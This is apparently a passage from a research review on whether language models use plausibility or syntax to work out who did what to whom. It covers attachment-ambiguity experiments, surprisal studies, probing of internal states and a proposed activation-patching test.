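The bodyguard sentence is a translation from Turkish. Karakaş (2026) wrote 40 such sentences for *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning*. High attachment is the more plausible reading in half of them and low attachment in the other half, as separate plausibility ratings confirmed. Turkish puts the relative clause before both nouns, in the order "from reporters running away, the model's bodyguard", so the low noun, "model", is again nearer the clause.

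The less plausible reading of Karakaş's sentences was always possible, since a bodyguard might run away from reporters too. An earlier Turkish study used sentences with phrases like "the nephew of the principal who was enrolled in the school", where one reading makes little sense because principals don't enrol as pupils. A reader of Karakaş's sentences has to weigh two possible events instead of rejecting an absurd one.

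Karakaş recruited 102 Turkish speakers and excluded 16 who were unusually fast or slow. The remaining 86 read the sentences and quickly answered questions about who had done what. They chose high attachment 26.3 percent of the time when plausibility favoured low attachment and 65.2 percent when it favoured high. Across sentences, their choices had a correlation of 0.85 with the plausibility ratings.

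The language models did a different task. Karakaş gave them each sentence followed by two short continuations, one that fits only high attachment and one that fits only low. The score of a continuation *y* with *k* tokens, after the sentence *x*, is the average logarithm of the probabilities the model gives to its tokens:

*s*(*y* | *x*) = (1/*k*) × [log P(*y*₁ | *x*) + log P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log P(*yₖ* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *yₖ*₋₁)]

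Averaging stops a continuation from scoring lower just because it is longer. The model counts as choosing high attachment if the high-attachment continuation has the higher score. For example, if the two tokens of the high continuation have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5, its score is about −1.15. If those of the low continuation have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, its score is about −1.50, so the model chooses high attachment.

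| Percent high attachment | Plausibility favours low | Plausibility favours high | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 26.3 | 65.2 | +38.9 |
| Turkish GPT-2 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, 1.5 billion parameters | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| Qwen3-30B | 90 | 70 | −20 |

None of the models' shifts was statistically significant. DeepSeek chose high attachment 12 times out of 20 in one condition and 10 out of 20 in the other, a shift of 10 points. The margin of error is about 31 points either way, so its true shift could be as large as the human one. Karakaş tested Qwen3 on only 20 of the 40 sentences, and its 20-point reversal is a difference of two sentences. Even with so few sentences, a shift as large as the human one looks unlikely for GPT-2 and Qwen3.

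Karakaş also compared how strongly Qwen3 preferred one continuation over the other. Plausibility had a statistically detectable effect on this preference, again in the wrong direction. Qwen3's preference for high attachment was about 5.7 natural-log units greater when plausibility favoured low attachment. Since the scores are averages per token, this is a factor of roughly 300 for each token. That is surprisingly large for a subtle difference in plausibility. Some continuations may have contained words to which Qwen3 assigned low probability for unrelated reasons.

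The scoring may also explain why Qwen3 chose high attachment so often. In the Turkish sentence, the bodyguard is the subject of the main clause and the last person mentioned. Qwen3 may therefore assign a higher probability to a continuation about the bodyguard, regardless of who ran away. Researchers could check this by scoring the same continuations after "The model's bodyguard was very strong", without the relative clause, and subtracting these scores from the originals.

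Karakaş suggests that language models may have learned which events are likely but fail to apply that knowledge while working out a sentence's structure. But the experiment didn't test whether these language models had learned that fashion models run away from reporters more often than bodyguards do. A small Turkish GPT-2 may not have learned this. Qwen3 is more capable, but it uses only 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters for each token, and Karakaş acknowledges leaving out the strongest models for Turkish. The paper's subtitle, "Humans Succeed, Large Language Models Do not", is therefore much too general.

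### Larger models and more obvious clues

Larger models did use plausibility in a bigger study that Karakaş cites. Lee, Scheinberg and colleagues wrote 96 sets of sentences in each of six languages for *Who Relies More on World Knowledge and Bias for Syntactic Ambiguity Resolution* (2025). One English set starts with "The doctor met the son of the man who had a beard", where either person could have the beard. Replacing "man" with "woman" makes it more likely that the son has the beard (high attachment), while replacing "son" with "daughter" makes it more likely that the man does (low attachment).

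The researchers asked 65 English speakers and three language models the same kind of question, such as "Who had a beard?", with the two nouns as possible answers. The table converts their results into rates of high attachment so that the shifts can be compared with those in the Turkish study.

| Percent high attachment | Plausibility favours low | No clear clue | Plausibility favours high | Shift in points |
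|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11.5 | 26.8 | 64.1 | 52.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 15.4 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| GPT-4o | 2.2 | 19.7 | 74.3 | 72.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.6 | 15.7 | 57.5 | 52.9 |

Claude and GPT-4o responded to plausibility more strongly than people did, and Llama responded about as strongly as people. All three still clearly preferred the nearer noun (low attachment). The models were near-perfect only when the plausibility clue favoured low attachment, although Lee and colleagues describe them as near-perfect on both kinds of clue. When the clue favoured high attachment, even GPT-4o chose the less plausible person about a quarter of the time.

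Weaker clues may explain why the Turkish results were so different. Plausibility multiplied people's odds of choosing high attachment by about 5 in the Turkish experiment and by about 14 in the English one. Deciding that a woman probably has no beard takes less judgment than deciding which of two people would run from reporters. The models in the English experiment were also larger, and they answered a direct question. The position of the relative clause probably isn't the reason, since Japanese and Korean also put the clause before both nouns, and GPT-4o's shift was about 70 points in each.

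The researchers prepared the sentences with help from GPT-4o and an earlier Claude model. GPT-4o checked some of the intended clues, and the researchers revised sentences it flagged, so the final set may contain clues that are unusually easy for these models to use. The order of the answers also affected the results. When plausibility favoured high attachment, GPT-4o chose that answer 66 percent of the time if it came first and 83 percent if it came second.

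Lee and colleagues interpret the models' answers as rigid and people's as flexible, because people were more willing to accept a woman with a beard. Another of their sentences casts doubt on this interpretation. After "Mr. Johnson visited the baby of the mother who was in a stroller", many people answered that the mother was in the stroller. They may have been open to an unusual event, or they may have picked the nearer noun without much thought. Models and people also tended to fail on the same sentences. All three models gave the less plausible answer for 18 sentences, and at least ten people did the same for 11 of them.

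*Missing the cues* (Scheinberg, Lee and Agrawal, 2025) also found that models vary greatly in their use of plausibility. It tested eight Claude and GPT models on English sentences. The Claude 3.5 models often switched to high attachment when low attachment was implausible, but the GPT models rarely did. This is hard to reconcile with GPT-4o's 72-point shift, especially as three researchers worked on both studies. The wording of the prompts may explain the difference, since Scheinberg and colleagues found that prompt format affected the models' choices.

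Even without plausibility clues, a model's usual choice depends on the language and the task. *Multilingual Relative Clause Attachment Ambiguity Resolution in Large Language Models* (Lee, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) asked five models to identify the relative clause and then say whom it described. GPT-4o chose high attachment in under 1 percent of the English sentences, compared with 20 percent of the ambiguous ones in the bearded-man study. In Spanish, the rate ranged from 22 percent for GPT-4o to 88 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro. *Investigating Syntactic Biases in Multilingual Transformers* (Kamerath and De Santo, 2025) also found that models differed in Italian and English and often did not match human preferences.

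A model that strongly favors one noun by default needs a stronger clue to change its answer. If plausibility changes a model's answers only slightly, the cause may therefore be a strong default or weak sensitivity to plausibility. To separate the two, researchers would need to vary plausibility in several steps and find the point at which each model switches nouns.

### Familiar words and familiar patterns

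Models can also get roles wrong for reasons largely unrelated to plausibility or attachment. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected that the models used a shortcut called lexical overlap, accepting the second sentence whenever all its words appear in the first. The training data encouraged this, since 2,158 examples fitted the shortcut and only 261 contradicted it.

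BERT, the Google model that Asami and Sugawara later used, judged every time that a sentence with swapped roles followed from the original. For example, it accepted that "The lawyer called the judge" follows from "The judge called the lawyer". It therefore scored 0 percent on these sentences, where guessing would score 50. Plausibility can't explain this, because McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that fit together in either role. BERT could probably tell subjects from objects, since other research had found that it did well on tests of grammatical agreement, but it had apparently not learned to use that ability when judging whether one sentence follows from another.

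The full test also covered two related shortcuts. On a sample of its sentences, online workers scored 76 percent and linguists 97 percent. Adding 30,000 similar examples to the training data, about 8 percent of its original size, largely fixed BERT's errors, but BERT could also learn a new shortcut from them. In one version, the added examples included passives from which the second sentence did not follow, but none from which it did. BERT then treated the passive as a signal for the answer "no" and rejected every valid inference from one, such as concluding from "The lawyer was advised by the actor" that the actor advised the lawyer.

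In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar problem in newer models. They studied syntactic templates, common sequences of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, name, verb. "Where is Paris located?" and the meaningless "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" both have this template, and a model they tested answered "France" to both.

The researchers studied the effect under controlled conditions by training OLMo-2, a family of open models, on 21,606 facts from Wikipedia. Each type of fact, such as a person's birthplace or a film's genre, had its own template. They then changed the wording, the template or both. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from the largest version, with 13 billion parameters.

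| Wording | Template for that type of fact | Template for another type of fact |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 94 | 40 |
| Synonyms | 93 | 42 |
| Words with the opposite meaning | 93 | 56 |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 13 | 24 |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 84 | 50 |

OLMo-2 was almost as accurate when some words were replaced with their opposites as it was with the original wording, so it evidently made little use of what those words meant. Its accuracy fell by 54 points when the template came from another type of fact. Shaib and colleagues conclude that syntax can override meaning.

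The other two rows don't fit that conclusion well. A model that followed the template alone should have handled random words and failed on paraphrases, but this one did the opposite. The training sentences also encouraged use of the template because they were deliberately vague, stating for example that one thing "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" another. If a sentence about a writer doesn't specify whether it calls for a birthplace or a native language, the template may be the only clue.

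The evidence for commercial models is weaker. When GPT-4o judged whether a text was positive or negative, its accuracy on prompts reworded with synonyms fell from 69 percent with familiar templates to 36 percent with others. But Shaib and colleagues couldn't see its training data, so they counted a template as familiar for a given text if GPT-4o had already answered correctly with it. They were therefore comparing prompts that had worked with prompts that had failed, which made some drop almost inevitable. They call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, and they didn't test reasoning models.

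### Is there a general preference for meaning?

The attachment results make it unlikely that models generally prefer meaning over structure. Such a preference should be easiest to see when the grammar allows both readings, because following plausibility then breaks no rule. Yet GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which used plausibility more than people did, still often chose the nearer noun when it was less plausible. BERT's mistakes with swapped roles show that a model can get the agent and patient wrong even when both answers are equally plausible, so an error about who did what doesn't by itself show that a model relied on meaning.

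Models seem to use plausibility as one of several clues, along with how near a noun is and how familiar the wording is. Its effect depends on the model, the prompt and how obvious the clue is. On this view, the large CenterBench gaps and the small shifts in Turkish are consistent. Plausibility can have a large effect when a model can't follow six nested clauses and has few other clues, and a small effect when the model already tends strongly to choose one of two nouns.

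A model that fails to parse a sentence therefore won't necessarily guess the most plausible event, which limits how widely the fallback explanation can be applied. Turkish GPT-2 might well guess something else. The assumption that a model will guess the plausible event is more reasonable for Claude, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the predecessor of the model with the widest CenterBench gap at depth 6, made strong use of plausibility when the grammar left the choice open. The best test would give one model both ambiguous and nested sentences, with the same nouns, verbs and events. If the model's use of plausibility in the ambiguous sentences predicted its wrong answers in the nested ones, fallback would become a more convincing explanation of those errors.

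## Evidence from word probabilities and internal states

A model may answer wrongly about an implausible sentence because it failed to parse the sentence (fallback) or because it parsed the sentence but preferred the plausible reading (override). Madhusudan and colleagues argue that the CenterBench gaps show that models rely on meaning "regardless of their internal representations". That is a reasonable claim about the models' answers, but distinguishing fallback from override requires looking inside the model.

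Researchers can look at the probabilities a model gives to words as it reads, or at its internal states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each word.

### Surprisal and the stolen diamond

Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the word after reading the words before it:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | preceding words)

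Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2, and each halving of a word's probability adds one bit. A word with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with probability 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. The surprisal of a sequence is the sum of the surprisals of its words.

In *Hierarchical Representation in Neural Language Models*, Wilcox, Levy and Futrell (2019) used surprisal to test whether models match nouns and verbs in nested sentences. They compared sentences such as "The diamond that the thief stole glittered" with versions that swap the verbs, such as "The diamond that the thief glittered stole". The paper describes 40 test items, but Madhusudan and colleagues report 28, possibly from a later version of the test set.

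The "ordering effect" is the total surprisal of the two verbs in the swapped version minus their total in the original. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Sentence | First verb | Second verb | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond that the thief stole glittered. | 10 bits | 8 bits | 18 bits |
| The diamond that the thief glittered stole. | 10 bits | 12 bits | 22 bits |

The ordering effect here is 4 bits. A model that associated thieves with stealing and diamonds with glittering but did not use the order of the verbs would show an effect of zero.

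Wilcox and colleagues tested three neural networks. One was an early Transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, and the other two were LSTMs, an older design that carries a running summary from word to word. All three showed a positive ordering effect in the nested sentences, even with "in the black mask" added after "the thief". A simple baseline that predicts each word from the previous four showed a reliable effect only in unnested sentences such as "The thief stole".

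As in the invented example, most of the effect came from the second verb. After "The diamond that the thief", the networks gave "stole" and "glittered" about the same probability, although the subject of the next verb has to be the thief. Wilcox and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned something like a stack for storing nouns and retrieving them in reverse order, but that their use of it depended on the particular words.

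The second verb doesn't test that ability alone, because "glitter" doesn't take an object. "The diamond that the thief glittered" is therefore already ungrammatical, and a model may assign a low probability to whatever comes next. These pairs differ in grammar as well as plausibility, whereas most of CenterBench's implausible sentences are grammatical.

Larger models soon did well on this kind of test. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* reports that GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, was nearly perfect on a group of tests that included these nested sentences. Extra words before the critical verb did not affect its scores.

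A model can interpret a sentence correctly and still assign it high surprisal. A reader who understands that a waiter delivered the mail should still find it surprising, because waiters seldom do that. Surprisal can show that a model is sensitive to both structure and meaning, but not which one would determine its answer.

### When nonsense is more surprising than bad grammar

In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (September 2025), Leivada, Montero and colleagues compared 50 ordinary sentences with four altered versions of each. All eight models they tested, which had between 1 and 32 billion parameters, assigned lower probabilities to sentences that made no sense than to ungrammatical ones.

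| Sentence | Type |
|---|---|
| John was craving a glass of cold water. | Ordinary |
| John was craving a glass of cold beer. | Ordinary, with a less frequent phrase |
| John was craving a glass of water cold. | Ungrammatical |
| John was craving a glass of cold tears. | Odd but possible |
| John was craving a glass of cold laptops. | Nonsensical |

The researchers reasoned that if surprisal is a good guide to grammar, the ungrammatical sentences should stand out. These had higher surprisal than the ordinary sentences, but the nonsensical ones had higher surprisal still, by 2.3 to 4.7 bits after adjusting for word length and frequency. The odd but possible sentences were about as surprising as the ungrammatical ones for seven models and more surprising for the eighth.

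Leivada and colleagues conclude that surprisal is not a reliable proxy for grammaticality. This follows from their results, since high surprisal could come from bad grammar or from an event that is absurd or merely odd.

This result doesn't show that models are more sensitive to meaning than to structure. The ungrammatical version reads as a normal sentence, "John was craving a glass of water", until its last word, "cold", which is not unusual near "water". "Laptops", in the absurd version, would be unexpected anywhere in the sentence. A worse grammatical error or a milder absurdity might have reversed the result, and there is no common scale for matching the severity of the two kinds of violation.

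The researchers also object to earlier studies that compared only grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, because any extra surprisal will seem to come from grammar. But a controlled comparison is meant to hold other things equal. If two sentences contain the same words and express the same message, and a model consistently gives the grammatical one a higher probability, the model has probably learned something about word order.

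None of these sentences tests who did what to whom. A 2024 study by Kauf and colleagues, described by Leivada and colleagues, comes closer. Models tended to give "The teacher bought the laptop" a higher probability than "The laptop bought the teacher", but they were less consistent in favoring "The nanny tutored the boy" over "The boy tutored the nanny". Each pair contains the same words, so a consistent preference shows that word order affected the probabilities. That preference doesn't show whether a model would answer "the laptop" if asked who bought the teacher.

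### How internal states represent agent and patient

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, looked for agents and patients in the internal states of four models: BERT, GPT-2 small, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Persimmon (8 billion). They chose models trained only to predict words, without the later training on human feedback that chatbots receive.

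In their sentences either noun could plausibly be the agent, so plausibility gave no help. They started with 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author" and wrote four variants of each:

| Variant | Roles | Grammar |
|---|---|---|
| The attorney rescued the writer. | Same | Same |
| The author was saved by the lawyer. | Same | Different |
| The author saved the lawyer. | Reversed | Same |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer. | Reversed | Different |

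The researchers took each model's internal state at the full stop, or at a special marker for the whole sentence in BERT. They then compared the states of two sentences, *a* and *b*, using cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The result is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96.

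In all four models, a sentence like "The lawyer saved the author" was usually closer to "The author saved the lawyer" than to its own passive version. If roles mattered most, the passive version would have been closer. The pattern was weakest in Llama 2, but even there it held for roughly five out of six sets of sentences.

People's ratings showed the opposite pattern. The 117 participants rated the active and passive versions as much more similar to each other than the two sentences with reversed roles. They rated the passive version about as similar to the original as the version with synonyms.

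The models' results show which differences affect the internal state most, but not whether the roles are missing from it. The sentence with reversed roles also has an advantage in similarity because it contains exactly the same words as the original, while the passive adds "was" and "by". The comparison with people is loose too, because someone asked to rate similarity can choose to focus on meaning, while cosine similarity combines everything in the state.

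#### Searching for a smaller signal

Denning and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment to check whether a small part of the internal state encoded the roles. They wrote 1,200 sentences about giving in 12 structures, from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who the milk was given to by the man". The giver is the agent, and the researchers treated the recipient as the patient.

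They trained a classifier, a simple program that sorts items into categories, to detect from the internal states whether two sentences had the same roles or reversed ones. They trained it on ten of the structures and tested it on the other two, so it couldn't succeed by memorizing where the agent appears in each structure. Guessing would be right half the time.

Most accuracies were below 60 percent. The highest, about 63 percent, came from the fifth layer of GPT-2, but accuracy there ranged from 32 to 99.5 percent depending on which structures the researchers held out. For comparison, about 70 percent of people rated pairs with the same roles as more similar than pairs with reversed roles.

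Attention heads gave a much clearer signal. The researchers could test them only in BERT, because the other models relate each word only to earlier ones. Using only the attention between words in one head of BERT's eleventh layer, a classifier identified matching roles 79 percent of the time. In most structures, the verb's attention to the agent was stronger than its attention to the patient, whichever came first.

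BERT had therefore extracted the roles, at least for part of its processing. The experiment doesn't show whether BERT uses that information in its predictions, and Denning and colleagues leave that question for future work. BERT is small and dates from 2018, so the result may not hold for current models.

#### Subjects and objects in newer models

More recent models do record the subject and object in their internal state at the full stop. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, trained simple classifiers that read the subject, verb and object from that state with high accuracy in Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B.

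Zhang and McCoy propose that such a state is approximately a sum of pairs, each combining a word with its role. For "The actor will see the chef", the sum is:

(actor ⊗ subject) + (see ⊗ verb) + (chef ⊗ object)

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in the word's list by every number in the role's list. "The chef will see the actor" contains the same words but gives a different sum, because each noun combines with the other role. After a further adjustment fitted to each model, this description accounted for more than 60 percent of the variation in the three models' states.

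However, all the sentences had the same structure, with the subject first, so the models could have been representing the subject only as the first noun. Denning and colleagues used a harder test, in which the classifier had to recognize the same roles in new structures. Together, the two studies suggest that a model's state at the end of a sentence records the order of the nouns more clearly than who acted on whom.

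### Separating syntax from meaning in DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3, one of the models tested on CenterBench, stores sentence structure and meaning in partly separate ways. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) isolated each by averaging the model's internal states across sentences. "We must carefully observe the rules" and "We can barely see the stars" have the same sequence of parts of speech but different meanings. Averaging the states of many such sentences should largely cancel out the meanings and leave the structure. To isolate meaning, the paper averaged the states of a sentence's translations into six languages.

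They could then remove either component from the state *X* of a sentence. If *S* is the average for its structure, the state without that component is:

*X* − ((*X* · *S*) / |*S*|²) *S*

This subtracts the part of *X* that points in the same direction as *S*. To test the effect, the researchers trained a classifier to name the sequence of parts of speech and checked how often a sentence's true paraphrase was among the three closest candidates. The table gives the results from the best layer in each case.

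| Component removed | Parts of speech identified, percent | Paraphrase among the closest three, percent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 85 |
| Meaning | 85 | 66 |
| Structure | 10 | 90 |

Sentences with the same structure had similar states throughout the network, while paraphrases became similar mainly in the middle layers. In a separate comparison across layers, removing meaning hardly changed the similarity between sentences with the same structure, but removing structure made paraphrases less similar. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that removing structure also removes information about which noun goes where, which is part of the meaning. In the table, however, removing structure slightly helped the search for paraphrases, so whether meaning depends on structure in these states seems to depend on the measure.

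The study provides little evidence about agents and patients, because its definition of structure leaves them out. "The waiter seated the mailman" and "The mailman seated the waiter" have the same sequence of parts of speech and therefore the same structural average. The information DeepSeek-V3 uses to work out who did the seating must be elsewhere in the state. The sentences had at most ten words. The researchers also didn't change any states while the model was generating text, so they couldn't see how either component affects an answer.

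### Do syntax probes detect structure?

If a probe fails to find the correct parse, the model may still represent it. Researchers often look for parses with structural probes, which are trained to recover a diagram of the links between words. The probe transforms the model's internal states so that words separated by few links in the diagram are close together. In "The cat that the dog chased meowed", one link should connect "cat" with "meowed", although four words stand between them.

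Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, trained such probes on ordinary web sentences, using Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. They tested the probes on ordinary sentences and on 80,000 sentences built to vary one property at a time. Overall, the probes did much better than a baseline using the untransformed states, so they were detecting some structure. But their accuracy fell when linked words were far apart or deep in the diagram. Three extra words between a subject and its verb lowered accuracy by about 40 points. In "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probes tended to link "are" to "cabinet" as well as to "keys".

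In nested sentences, the probes did best on the innermost noun and verb, which are adjacent, and worse on the outer pairs. On the innermost pair, they did no better than the untransformed states. The outer pairs matter most for CenterBench, where a model has to match "the waiter" at the beginning with "delivered mail" at the end.

Surprisal had almost no effect on the probes' accuracy, which suggests that the links the probes found don't depend much on how predictable the words are. This is some evidence that models represent structure separately from expectations about meaning. But surprisal isn't the same as plausibility, and the study didn't compare likely and unlikely agents for the same verb.

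Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that the errors could come from the probe or from the model. Most links in the training sentences were between neighbouring words, so the probes were trained on few long links. A model may also store structure in a form that a simple probe can't detect.

A successful probe, by contrast, may find information that the model doesn't use. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) makes this point about models writing rhyming couplets. To find out which states influenced the rhyme, the researchers replaced states with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. Replacing the state at the line break redirected the rhyme in Gemma-3-27B but had no effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, where the state at the last word of the first line mattered instead.

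### Changing the state and watching the result

Replacing a state in this way is called activation patching. It gives better evidence than probing because it shows whether the state affects the model's output. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) patched a small model's state at a word that mentions the subject a second time, and this reversed the model's average preference. But patching replaces everything in the state at once, so the experiment couldn't show whether the reversal was due to the repetition, the identity of the word or something else.

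*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) used a more selective method, switching off individual neurons that respond to particular roles, such as the agent or the time of an event. "Agent" neurons helped small models identify roles but interfered in large ones, while "time" neurons mattered at every size. Larger models may therefore organize information about agents differently, and finding a neuron that responds to agents isn't enough to show that a model needs it.

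The closest evidence on whether models use their parse to answer questions comes from garden-path sentences. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, divided models' internal states into simpler features and looked for those that determine which reading a model prefers. Many of these features tracked syntax, though some reflected shortcuts with no grammatical basis. Most active features supported one reading, but some supported the other, so the models seemed to represent both readings.

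The models did not reuse these features when they answered questions about the sentence. So a model could represent the right structure while reading and still answer without using it, much as Bader and Meng argued that people parse sentences correctly but make mistakes when answering questions about them. The finding isn't conclusive, because other features could pass the same information on to the answer.

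No one appears to have published an experiment that changes a model's internal signal for plausibility and then checks its answers about agents and patients.

### How to tell fallback from override inside a model

Such an experiment could use deeply nested, implausible sentences for which a model wrongly gives the plausible answer. Researchers would first train a probe on neutral nested sentences to identify which noun the model has matched with which verb. They would need to confirm that the probe works at long distances, using sentences that the model answers correctly. They could then apply it to the sentences the model got wrong, and alter the model's internal states to see whether and how its answers change.

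| Test on a wrong answer | Result if fallback | Result if override |
|---|---|---|
| Read the noun–verb match with the probe | No match, or a wrong one | The correct match |
| Weaken the signal for plausibility | The model guesses other nouns | The correct answer returns |
| Insert the correct noun–verb match | The correct answer returns | Little changes |

The two interventions matter because the probe alone could mislead in either direction. To weaken the plausibility signal, researchers could estimate it from the average difference between plausible and implausible sentences with the same words and structure. Removing all of a sentence's meaning, as Acevedo and colleagues did, would remove too much. To insert the correct match, researchers could adapt the method in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), which edits a single subject or object in a model's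 encoding of a two-clause sentence.

Some errors may fit neither column. If a model has only a weak parse, both interventions might help, because plausibility determines the answer only when the structural signal is weak. Hanna and Mueller's result raises another possibility, that the model forms the correct match while reading but the match doesn't reach the part that produces the answer. The probe would then point to override, but weakening plausibility would leave the model guessing, as in fallback.

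DeepSeek-V3 would be a practical choice for these tests because its weights are public. It had the smallest median gap of the three CenterBench models, but it still did much worse on easy questions about deeply nested sentences when the sentences were implausible. Outside researchers can't run these tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the largest median gap, because Anthropic has not released its weights.
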